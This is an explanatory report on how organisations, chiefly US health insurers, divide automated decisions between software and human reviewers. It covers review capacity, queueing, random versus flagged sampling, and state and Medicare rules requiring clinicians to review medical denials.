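# Human Review of High-Volume Automated Decisions: Capacity, Sampling and the Errors That Escape

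## Automated decisions, human review and the path of an insurance claim

An automated decision is one that software makes, or one that software proposes and a person merely confirms. Banks use automated decisions to screen card payments, online platforms use them to remove posts, and health insurers use them to approve treatments and pay bills. Most organisations that automate decisions in high volumes also employ people to review individual cases, because software makes mistakes and the law sometimes requires it. When the software handles thousands of cases a day, reviewers can read only a fraction of them, so the organisation has to decide which cases they read and what it can honestly claim about the rest.

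In a full review, a person examines the case file with the time, information and authority to change the decision. Clicking "accept" under a one-line summary may be called a review, but it is not a full one. Here, coverage means the share of all decisions that receive a full review, not what an insurance policy pays for. An escaped error is a wrong decision that takes effect because nobody reviewed it or because the reviewer missed the mistake.

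American health insurance is a good worked example. Insurers and the firms that administer health plans for them use some form of automation on the millions of claims they review each year, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. A claim passes several points where either software or a person could decide.

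### From the doctor's request to external review

In a hypothetical case, a doctor wants an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The patient's plan requires prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve care before the patient receives it. The doctor's office sends a request with a diagnosis and notes, and AI may have drafted part of it. At the insurer, software can check whether the scan needs authorisation, extract facts from the notes, compare them with the insurer's criteria and approve the request immediately. If the software does not approve the request, a nurse or doctor on the insurer's staff can read the file, ask for more records, and approve or refuse the scan.

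Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) reports that insurers approved more than 93 percent of requests from 2019 to 2023 in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare. It also reports that insurers' software and staff have no direct access to medical records and rely on summaries, which non-clinical staff at the doctor's office often prepare. Even a careful reviewer can therefore refuse a scan because the deciding fact is missing from the file.

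Then the patient has her scan. If she had needed a long hospital stay, the insurer might have reviewed the case again during treatment, which the industry calls concurrent review. Software can estimate when a patient should be ready to go home, and a clinician can disagree. The clinician's judgment is useful because, according to Stanford Health Policy, tools that assess discharge from rehabilitation hospitals rarely have data on whether anyone at home can help.

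After the scan, the clinic submits a claim, a request for payment built from billing codes. Even if the insurer authorised the scan, it still decides whether to pay and how much. Software checks that the patient was insured that day, that the clinic has not billed twice and that the codes fit together, and it looks up the contract price. A claim that passes can be paid without anyone opening it. One that fails a check may be denied, paid at a reduced amount or queued for a human examiner. In the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by the association of US state insurance commissioners, some insurers describe AI that recommends approvals, assesses the risk in high-dollar claims and routes claims to examiners "when needed".

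In a medical denial, the insurer refuses to pay because it judges the care not medically necessary. In an administrative denial, it refuses or reduces payment for coding, paperwork or coverage reasons. Legal requirements for a clinician to review denials mostly apply to medical ones, so insurers have more freedom to automate administrative ones.

The patient, or her doctor on her behalf, can appeal a denied claim to the insurer. AI tools can draft the appeal letter, and a member of the insurer's staff can reread the file and reverse the decision. If the insurer upholds the denial, people with private insurance can request external review, in which a body independent of the plan decides. An overturn is the full or partial reversal of a denial on appeal. It does not always mean the first decision was careless, since the appeal may include documents the first reviewer never had.

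### Three arrangements under one phrase

Insurers, and other organisations that automate decisions, divide the work between software and people in three main ways.

- **A person decides with software's help.** The software finds the relevant page of the medical record or summarises the notes. The person reaches the conclusion.
- **A person confirms what software proposes.** The software supplies an answer, such as "criteria not met", and the person accepts or rejects it.
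- **Software decides, and people check some cases afterwards.** Routine claims payment often works like this.

One claim can pass through all three on its way from request to appeal. The line between deciding and confirming is also less clear in practice than on an organisation chart. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, they may give medical reviewers a preconceived notion of the right answer. A reviewer who is formally responsible for the decision may then be confirming a proposal that nobody labelled as one. Time pressure has a similar effect. The insurer Cigna was accused of an extreme version of this, in which its doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files.

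All of these arrangements have "a human in the loop", but the phrase means only that a person is involved somewhere in the process. It does not specify whether that person acts before or after the decision takes effect, whether they act on every case or one in a thousand, or what power they have to reverse the decision. One insurer told the commissioners that machine learning models assess all of its drug authorisation requests, that there is "human involvement in all stages", and that a human makes any denial. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the human reads the file or endorses the model's result.

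Regulators have started to look at whether human review works in practice. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) summarises draft guidance for examiners that a working group of insurance commissioners circulated in autumn 2026. Examiners would consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse decisions and ever do so, whether they are qualified to evaluate the tool, and whether figures such as override rates show that the review works. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) raises similar questions about who the reviewers are and what mechanisms let them override the software.

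### How far insurers use AI

The best public figures come from the commissioners' survey. Sixteen states sent it out on 31 October 2024 and asked for answers by 22 January 2025. The 93 companies that responded were large, with more than $250 million in premiums in 2023 or a significant share of a state market. Seventy-eight of them (84 percent) said they used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Humphreys (2025) notes in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the survey used a broad definition that included generalised linear models, a long-established form of statistical regression, which the commissioners had left out of their earlier surveys of car and home insurers.

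Mello and colleagues report two other widely repeated figures, that 37 percent of the insurers were using AI for prior authorisation and 44 percent for claims adjudication, the step that settles whether and how much to pay. The counts in the NAIC report match those percentages only if one adds the insurers that expected to start using AI within a year to those already using it.

| Area | Already in production | Expected within a year | Both, as share of 93 | In production only, as share of 93 |
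|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 18 | 16 | 37% | 19% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 10 | 44% | 33% |

At the time of the survey, about a fifth of these insurers used AI in prior authorisation and a third used it in claims. Humphreys gives different figures, 29 and 62 percent in production, which match the same counts if one excludes insurers that had no AI and no plans for it in that area. None of these figures should be treated as exact. Elsewhere in the survey, 29 companies said they had AI in production to review prior authorisations for approval in the individual market alone, which is inconsistent with a total of 18.

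The gap between approving and denying is too large for such inconsistencies to explain. Among the 76 companies that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review authorisation requests for approval, and 9 to review them for denial. One insurer explained that its model either approves a request or sends it to a human. The blog Healthcare Economist (2026) similarly reports that AI mostly automates the simplest authorisations while people still decide the most complex ones. Sending unapproved requests to a human is sensible, but the software can still influence refusals. Reviewers see only the requests it did not approve, and knowing this may make them sceptical from the start.

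The commissioners also asked what shares of each company's algorithms ran without human intervention, suggested an answer to a person, and only supplied information. These categories are close to the three arrangements. Of 84 companies, 30 reported at least some algorithms that ran with no human intervention, and 21 of those put the share at 5 percent. The percentage is of algorithms across the whole business, including marketing. Even at 5 percent, a single algorithm that pays routine claims could account for most of the decisions a company makes in a day. One respondent complained about this, asking whether to answer "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

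The survey's answers are now old for such a fast-moving field, but KFF still cited its adoption figure in May 2026. The commissioners have meanwhile focused on examining individual companies, with a 12-state pilot that began in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Insurance Business' *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* covers a newer industry survey, in which more than 90 percent of responding insurers and care providers expected to spend more on AI and cybersecurity over the next year. Its questions and respondents were different, so it cannot be used to update the 37 and 44 percent figures. Current use is probably higher than the commissioners found.

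### Two kinds of wrong decision

An insurer can pay money it does not owe or refuse to pay money it does owe. Software or a person can make either mistake, but the two mistakes harm different people and are discovered by different people.

If the insurer pays for the knee scan twice, it loses the money, or the employer does when it funds its workers' plan itself. In time the cost reaches everyone who pays premiums. The clinic has been paid and the patient has had her scan, so neither has much reason to complain, and they may not know about the error. Unless the insurer looks for it, the error can stay in the accounts permanently.

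A wrong refusal before treatment leaves the patient to wait, pay for the care herself or go without. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer repeatedly refused a liver transplant, then approved it after she found help with her appeal. When the refusal comes after treatment, either the clinic absorbs the loss or the patient gets a bill. Clinics also spend staff time reworking refused claims. TechTarget's *75% of health systems face rising claim denial rates* reports a survey of 204 billing specialists in which Experian Health, a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, stresses this extra work.

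Somebody always learns of a refusal, but they may not recognise when it is wrong or act on it. The Los Angeles Times reports that few patients appeal and many do not know that they can. Mello and colleagues partly blame letters that patients struggle to understand. In the 2025 data, people who appealed authorisation refusals by five large insurers won about half the time. This does not mean that half of all refusals were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely to have a strong case or a determined doctor.

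A review that relies on complaints and appeals will therefore find some wrong refusals but hardly any wrong payments. The insurer has a financial reason to look for wrong payments, which cost it money, but not for wrong refusals, which save it money if uncontested. A review designed by its finance department may therefore neglect wrong refusals.

### Flagged cases and random draws

Reviewers looking for errors can get their cases from flags or random audits. A flag is a rule or score that sends a case to a person because it looks risky, unusual or uncertain, such as a claim with a very large bill or a second scan of the same knee within a month. A random audit is a full review of cases drawn by chance, with known probability, whether or not they were flagged.

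Reviewing flagged claims and reviewing a random sample serve different purposes. Suppose reviewers find 40 wrong decisions in 200 flagged claims and 6 in 200 claims drawn with equal probability from all claims (the figures are invented). Flagging worked well, since the same effort turned up far more errors to correct, but the result doesn't show how often the software errs on unflagged claims. From the random sample, reviewers can estimate an error rate of roughly 3 in 100 for all claims and calculate the margin of error.

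Flags also depend on someone specifying, or a model learning, what a mistake looks like. Mello and colleagues note that the data behind an AI tool may lag behind changes in coverage policy. If an insurer relaxes its rule on knee scans in July and the software keeps applying the old one, the resulting refusals will look ordinary and may not be flagged. A random sample can catch them because every claim has a chance of being selected, but it is poor at finding rare errors. If one claim in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 will almost certainly contain no errors. Most organisations have reason to use both methods, but they must divide reviewers' limited time between them.

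## Comparing the number of decisions with the time reviewers have

This section and later ones use an invented claims department as an example. Its software makes 10,000 claim decisions a day. A full review takes 10 minutes, and each of the department's 20 reviewers has 6 hours a day for reviewing, after meetings, training and breaks. Each reviewer can therefore complete 36 full reviews a day, which gives the department a review capacity of 720 decisions a day and a coverage of 7.2 percent.

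To review every decision, the department would need about 278 reviewers, nearly fourteen times as many as it has. It could instead spread its 20 reviewers over all 10,000 claims, which would leave 43 seconds for each. That is enough time to read the software's summary and click "accept", but hardly enough to open the medical record, and reviewers miss errors when they rush. The department would report 100 percent coverage even though almost none of the claims had received a full review.

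In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for substantive review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the invented department, V × L is 100,000 minutes a day and C is 7,200. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must either skip some outputs or examine each one less thoroughly, and Naito notes that the chance of detecting an error falls in both cases. The organisation may not notice, because it mostly learns about the errors that reviewers catch.

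The 10-minute review time is usually the least certain number in this calculation. If a full review takes 20 minutes, coverage falls to 3.6 percent, so a department should time some real reviews before it plans around an estimate.

Coverage can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece from Insurance Thought Leadership, describes a hypothetical insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI, while its review team stays the same size. The share that people review falls from perhaps 10 percent to 5. Reviewing 5 percent would still mean 250 reviews a week instead of 100, so the team would have to work 2.5 times as fast. At the original pace, it would cover only 2 percent.

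### Backlogs, waits and deadlines

Suppose the department's rules select 800 of its 10,000 claims for review each day. The team can finish 720, so the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 1,600 after 20 working days. Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of claims completed per day. A claim that joins the queue on day 20 will therefore wait about 2.2 working days. If nothing changes for a year of 250 working days, the backlog will be 20,000 claims and the wait about 28 working days.

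Backlogs also take a long time to clear. If the inflow drops to 700 a day after the first 20 days, the team reduces the backlog by only 20 cases a day and needs another 80 working days to clear it.

A team that can review 720 claims a day can run into trouble if it accepts 715, because claims arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. When few claims arrive, reviewers sit idle, and they cannot save that time for a busy afternoon. When many arrive together, a queue forms, and the team can work it off only with its spare capacity, which is very small if reviewers are already busy 99 percent of the time.

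The table gives average waits calculated with standard queueing theory formulas, assuming that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, review times vary randomly around 10 minutes, and reviewers take cases in order of arrival.

| Share of reviewers' time in use | Cases a day for the team of 20 | Average wait when 20 reviewers share one queue | Average wait when one reviewer has a separate queue |
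|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 576 | 0.6 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 648 | 2.8 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 684 | 7.6 minutes | 190 minutes |
| 99% | 713 | 47 minutes | 990 minutes |

For a single reviewer, the average wait is the review time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of working time in use. As u approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. Cases wait much less when twenty reviewers share a queue, because one of them is likely to be free soon. In a department that routes cases to specialists, a lone cardiologist who is busy 95 percent of the time will have a queue of several hours even if the rest of the team has almost none. Real waits can be longer than those in the table, for example when most claims arrive on Monday morning.

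Some decisions can safely wait a few hours for review, but others take effect if nobody reviews them in time. In Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and a completed transfer is irreversible. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of the system in which software passes a transfer, blocks it or holds it for an analyst. If no analyst resolves a held transfer before the deadline, the money goes through.

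They sized the standard team of six analysts to be busy about 80 percent of the time, then ran the simulation with smaller teams. The results below are for a rule with fixed score cut-offs that ignored queue length.

| Analysts | Held transfers that went through unreviewed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 77% |

In the simulation, losing two of six analysts raised the share of transfers that went unreviewed from 2 to 59 percent, which is more than the lost working time alone would explain. A likely reason is that the analysts took the oldest transfers first, so when the queue was long they often started a review with only a few minutes left before the deadline.

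The timing of shifts mattered almost as much as the number of people. When Zeimarani and colleagues simulated spreading the same total analyst hours evenly over the day, 52 percent of held transfers expired, compared with 2 percent when staffing followed the arrival of transfers. They calibrated much of the simulator to data from Brazil's central bank, but they had no public source for how long a review takes, so the percentages depend on their assumption of a 6-minute median. Queueing theory predicts the steep rise.

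They also tested a rule that held fewer transfers as the queue grew. With three analysts, only 12 percent of the transfers it held expired, but about a third of victims' money was still lost, roughly the same share as under the fixed rule. With six analysts, 22 percent of the money was lost under this rule, compared with 12 percent under the fixed rule, which also blocked the highest-scoring transfers without review. A low expiry rate therefore doesn't show that a review prevents more harm, since an organisation can achieve one by sending fewer cases to its reviewers.

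Insurers face a similar choice about claims that no reviewer reaches. An insurer that pays these claims by default will miss wrong payments, while one that refuses them will miss wrong refusals. If the claims wait instead, clinics go unpaid, or patients go without treatment when the request was for prior authorisation. Anyone judging a review should ask which default applies and how often it is used. An insurer's count of cases "sent for human review" may include many that no human opened.

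### Evidence that output outruns review

Evidence that organisations run into this problem comes from expert opinion and one detailed case in software development. The expert opinion comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into themes, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

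Participants identified the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring while organisations roll out AI quickly as a barrier. They also mentioned the cost of keeping a human in the loop and the difficulty of hiring and training qualified staff. The report shows that practitioners regard human capacity as a constraint, but it doesn't give figures for how many organisations have these problems or how large the shortfall is, and it doesn't propose a solution. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, lists the balance between automated and human monitoring as an open question.

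In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

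The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had about doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

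The share of pull requests that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half. A silent approval can follow a careful reading. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did, so the increase came mainly from having more reviewers.

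A queue also formed for human review. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, that threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues attribute the fall to the company letting more changes bypass human review, which had not returned to its earlier speed. Monitoring only the overall figure would therefore miss the remaining delay in human review.

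Quality did not visibly collapse as a result of the reduced human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these are rough measures, as the researchers acknowledge, and would miss defects that nobody had yet found. The study also covers a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and its figures on review show a trend but don't prove its cause. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews consistent with that trend, which suggest that a growing number of pull requests may push developers to use AI for reviewing.

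Claims departments differ from software companies in many ways, and developers review code alongside their other work, but the way the company adapted is still relevant. Although more of its developers acted as reviewers, it closed most of the gap by moving review to software. Much of the remaining human review left no written record.

### Whether full review is really infeasible

Organisations often call full review infeasible, which can mean several things. It is physically possible for the invented department to employ 278 reviewers, since large insurers have many more employees than that. To call full review infeasible, the department would have to show that it costs more than it is worth.

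Suppose each reviewer costs $360 a day, so a full review costs $10 (these figures are also invented). Reviewing every decision would cost about $100,000 a day, or $25 million over 250 working days, compared with $1.8 million for the present team. Whether that is too much depends on how many errors the reviews correct and how much harm those errors would do. A hundred reviews cost $1,000. If they correct one wrong decision, they are worthwhile only if the average error does more than $1,000 of harm. If they correct five, the average error needs to do only more than $200 of harm.

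Averages obscure large differences between claims. Spending $10 to check an $80 laboratory bill rarely makes sense, but the same $10 is trivial compared with a hospital stay or a refused transplant. Reviewing all 10,000 claims may therefore be wasteful even when reviewing every claim in one category is clearly justified. The present team could read every case in any category with fewer than 720 cases a day, although it would then have no time for anything else.

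Comparing only 20 reviewers with 278 is also misleading, because the department could hire any number in between. A twenty-first reviewer would cost $360 a day and add 36 reviews, which is worthwhile if those reviews prevent more than $360 of harm. If the department sends its most error-prone claims to people first, each additional reviewer will find fewer errors than the last, and at some point hiring stops being worthwhile. That point could be 25 reviewers or 100, so an insurer that cannot review everything may still employ far too few people.

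The result also depends on whose losses count. Uncontested refusals save the insurer money, so if it counts only its own losses, reviewing them will hardly ever be worth $10. If it also counts the patient's unpaid bill or missed treatment, the same review may be worth the money. Anyone who calls full review "infeasible" should therefore state what a review costs, how much harm an error is estimated to cause, and who bears that harm.

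### Hiring, automating less and limiting the inflow

Hiring helps most when the number of decisions is stable. Naito shows that if the reviewing workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity once delays overload by only 2.6 years. In the invented department, doubling the staff to 40 would raise coverage to 14.4 percent, but 2.6 years of such growth would bring it back to 7.2 percent. Tools that halve the time per review have the same effect as doubling the staff. To hold coverage steady, an organisation has to increase its capacity at the same percentage rate as its workload.

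This argument is strongest where anyone can submit as much as they like. Naito's examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times November's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Insurance claims are more limited in number because each one should correspond to care that a patient received. Authorisation requests and appeals are less limited, since AI makes them easier to write and a doctor's office may send some that it would once have considered too much trouble. An insurer should look at the growth of claims, requests and appeals separately before it assumes that it can't hire enough reviewers.

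Another option is to automate less, but this saves reviewer time only when the software itself creates the extra work. If people made all 10,000 decisions at 10 minutes each, the department would again need 278 people, and nobody would be checking their work. Having people decide makes sense in categories where software performs badly or errors do great harm, but each of those decisions takes time that could have gone to reviewing others. At the software company, by contrast, AI tools wrote most of the additional changes, so the company could reduce the work by choosing to produce less.

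Another option is to make the software more accurate, which reduces the number of errors if volume stays the same. But if the error rate halves while the number of decisions doubles, as many people receive a wrong decision as before. Naito argues that in fields where errors do severe harm, the number of people affected matters more than whether software errs less often than people. For small claims where errors are easy to correct, the comparison with people seems more reasonable.

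Naito proposes limiting the inflow of submissions. The institution caps the total time its reviewers spend each week at a level that lets them work carefully. It estimates how much work each submission will take from features that software can count, such as pages and references. Short submissions within a person's regular allowance go straight into the queue. For long or additional ones, the submitter must give up time. In Naito's illustration, they wait two hours or more per submission at an office that checks identity documents. Naito does not recommend this method, but uses it to show that a limit could work without anyone judging content or charging money.

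The case for such a limit is that overloaded institutions ration review anyway, through long delays and superficial checks, usually without admitting it. An explicit limit lets people see and challenge the rationing rules, and lets reviewers give proper attention to the submissions they do examine.

A limit protects reviewers from overload, but it causes considerable delay and does not prevent a backlog. If 800 cases a day arrive and the institution admits 720, the other 80 wait outside the queue, unless some people decide not to submit because of the limit. Naito's simulation illustrates how many cases might have to wait or be turned away. In the median run, overload arrived after eight years with the full design and after five with extra reviewing capacity alone. By year 10, half of the demand still exceeded capacity under the full design, compared with 82 percent under extra capacity alone.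 After 20 years, the figure was above 90 percent for both. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and the full design loses most of its advantage if submitters learn to get around the scoring within about six years.

Naito also concedes that waiting is hardest on people with disabilities and those in remote areas, and that submitters with enough money can pay others to wait for them. These objections are more serious in health insurance. Someone who files a speculative patent application can be asked to wait, but a patient cannot choose when they need a scan. The insurer may also gain from the delay if some patients give up.

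An insurer could avoid much of this by limiting its software instead of its patients. The software could approve requests freely but refuse them only after a full review, and the insurer would approve any request that nobody had reviewed by a fixed deadline. If the software proposed 800 refusals a day and reviewers could read 720, the remaining 80 would become approvals. The insurer would pay for some care it does not owe, which would give it a financial reason to hire more reviewers.

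## Finding which decisions the law requires a person to review

An organisation that cannot review every decision should first find out which reviews the law requires, because those take up reviewers' time before it can choose other cases. In American health insurance, the main review duties apply when an insurer refuses care on medical grounds. Several states and the federal Medicare programme forbid insurers to leave such refusals to software, although they generally let software approve care.

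### State laws on medical denials

California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025 and became a model for other states. It covers insurers' decisions about medical necessity before, during and after treatment (*California SB 1120*, 2024, in AGORA's database of AI laws). Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity; only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. Modifying care could mean approving five days of rehabilitation when the doctor asked for ten.

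The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, but the law sets no minimum time for the review. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal, which makes it harder to sign refusals without reading them.

After receiving the information it needs, an insurer has five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. If it misses the deadline, it must explain what is holding up the decision, and the state can fine it, but the request is not automatically approved.

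Whether software may approve requests is less clear than summaries of the law suggest. The ban on software covers only denying, delaying and modifying, and another provision lets an insurer's staff approve requests without holding a clinical licence. But the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to licensed professionals, and an approval could count as one. It is also unclear whether software that approves simple requests immediately and queues the rest has delayed those in the queue, because the provisions on software define "artificial intelligence" but not "delay". An insurer that relies on automatic approval in California should get legal advice on both points.

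The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or prior authorisation that is based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Because of the word "solely", a director can still give a software recommendation a lot of weight.

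The Arizona duty narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. According to an Arizona House summary, an early version required a health care provider to review every denial, except those for incomplete paperwork, enrolment status or a type of care that the plan excludes altogether. It also banned the use of AI to deny claims. A later House version limited the AI ban to denials involving medical judgment, such as whether a treatment is experimental. The final law covers only denials based on medical necessity and does not mention AI. Some administrative denials, such as those over a disputed billing code, therefore do not need the human review that the early version would have required.

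Texas and Maryland also passed laws in 2025. Texas SB 815 forbids companies that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", but allows automation for administrative support and fraud detection. The word "partly" could matter a great deal, because if AI writes the summary that persuades a doctor to refuse, someone could argue that it partly made the decision. Maryland's HB 820 is closer to California's law, but requires insurers to review their tools at least quarterly.

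None of these state laws covers everyone with private insurance. Most Americans with coverage through work belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, generally keeps state insurance laws from applying to those plans. Federal rules require a person to decide appeals. That person must not have made the first decision, and must consult a health professional if the refusal involved medical judgment. The rules do not require a clinician to make the first refusal. A firm that handles claims for both self-funded and state-regulated plans may therefore have to provide a clinician's review for one patient but not for another with the same knee injury.

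### Medicare's rules and the WISeR pilot

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, require a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a request before a plan refuses all or part of it on medical grounds. The reviewer must know Medicare's coverage criteria and have expertise in the relevant field, so a dermatologist may be the wrong person to review a request for a spinal operation.

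In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told plans that they could use algorithms to assist with decisions but had to base each decision on the individual patient. For example, a plan may not end a patient's stay in a nursing facility solely because software predicted that similar patients would be ready to leave.

Medicare Advantage rules also make approvals hard to undo. Once a plan has authorised care, it generally cannot later refuse to pay on the grounds that the care was medically unnecessary, or reopen the decision without good cause or evidence of fraud. This protects patients and clinics that relied on the approval, but the insurer cannot count on a later check of the claim to correct a wrong automatic approval.

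Traditional Medicare has required prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026, CMS began testing wider use of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The model excludes emergencies and services where a substantial delay would endanger the patient.

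Under WISeR, software can help to approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage requirements. A doctor who does not request authorisation faces a review of the claim before payment instead. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it, or provide the service anyway and appeal if Medicare denies the claim. Requiring a clinician does not remove the financial incentive to refuse borderline requests, because CMS pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they avert. CMS adjusts that payment for quality, which weakens the incentive but does not reverse it.

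### What insurers have to check and report

The duty to have a person review each denial is separate from any duty to check whether the whole system makes good decisions.

| Rule | Checks and reporting |
|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Insurer periodically reviews the tool's performance and tracks complaints and trends; state can inspect the tool |
| Arizona HB 2175 | None in the act |
| Texas SB 815 | State can audit the use of automated systems at any time |
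| Maryland HB 820 | Insurer reviews the tool at least quarterly and reports to the state whether software was used in making denials |
| Medicare Advantage | Plan publishes yearly figures on authorisation requests approved, refused and approved after appeal |
| WISeR | CMS measures quality and adjusts the companies' pay |

None of the four state laws requires insurers to sample a set share of decisions. California's requirement to review a tool's "performance, use, and outcomes" comes closest, and an insurer could meet it with a random audit. It could probably also meet it by comparing monthly totals, which would show a sudden rise in refusals but not a constant rate of wrong ones. The Medicare Advantage figures have a similar weakness, since they show wrong refusals only when patients appeal.

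The laws produce records that would make an audit easier. In California, an insurer must be able to name the professional behind each refusal. Arizona already required a medical director with an active Arizona licence to sign each written refusal of prior authorisation and explain the reason (Arizona Legislature, 2025). An auditor can count how many refusals each person signed in a day and compare the total with the time available.

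### Why the duties attach to refusals

All of these rules generally require a person to review medical denials, including partial ones, and leave review of most approvals and administrative denials to the insurer's discretion. Whether they cover a reduced payment depends on the reason for the reduction. A clinician has to be involved if the insurer pays for a shorter hospital stay because it considers the last two days unnecessary, but usually no one has to be involved if it pays less because software changed a billing code.

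One reason to treat refusals differently is that a patient who wrongly loses treatment may not recover, while a wrong payment usually costs only money. Doctors' organisations also see refusals as clinical decisions. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025) argued that physicians should make these decisions because they can form nuanced judgments about each patient's needs. Supporters of California's bill similarly argued, in a statement on a California State Senate website, that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history.

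There is also a practical reason to require review only for refusals. Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 93 percent of authorisation requests, so extending the duty to approvals would multiply the number of mandatory reviews at least fourteenfold. Patients would wait longer for care that nobody disputes, and clinicians would have less time to review refusals.

The weakest part of the pattern is the line between medical and administrative denials. A patient with an unpaid hospital bill is no better off because the claim was denied over a billing code. Insurers can also describe some refusals either way. Suppose the notes for a knee scan do not record the result of a physical examination. The insurer can conclude that the scan is not medically necessary, which requires a clinician, or that the request is incomplete, which may not require one. In the invented department, a medical refusal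 costs the insurer $10 more than an administrative one because of the review, so the insurer has a reason to call the refusal administrative even if nobody intends to evade the law. A regulator could check whether administrative denials rose when a review law took effect.

Another objection is that wrong approvals can also hurt patients, since unnecessary surgery carries risks. CMS used this argument to justify WISeR. It is a good reason to check some approvals but a weak reason to have a clinician read all of them, because there are so many and a treating doctor has already recommended the care.

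A duty to review can also apply whether or not a refusal is medical. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to adverse outcomes of consequential decisions in the areas it covers. For lenders, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a consumer can request meaningful human review after an adverse outcome, and the company must provide it to the extent "commercially reasonable". The factors that determine what is commercially reasonable include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to provide a review must support that decision with specific evidence.

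Colorado thus makes lenders do roughly the calculation from the previous section before they call a review infeasible. But the consumer has to ask for the review, so the rule has the same weakness as relying on appeals. The number of reviews is also harder to predict than under a rule that covers every medical denial.

### The insurance commissioners' guidance

The 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) covers insurers' use of AI in general, including in claims, so it applies to approvals and administrative denials that the state laws on medical denials leave out. The bulletin is a template that state insurance regulators can adopt to explain how existing law applies to AI. About 24 states had adopted it by March 2026, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026).

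Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI, with controls in proportion to the risk for consumers. To judge that risk, it should consider:

- the nature of the decision
- the type and degree of potential harm
- how far people are involved in the final decision
- how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the consumer
- how much it relies on data and models from other companies

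The bulletin sets no sampling percentage, which is sensible in one respect because the right share differs so much between kinds of claim. But the insurer assesses the risk itself, and could decide that a small sample is enough because a larger one would be expensive. The bulletin's focus on consumers at least gives a regulator grounds to object if an insurer checks only for payments that cost it money.

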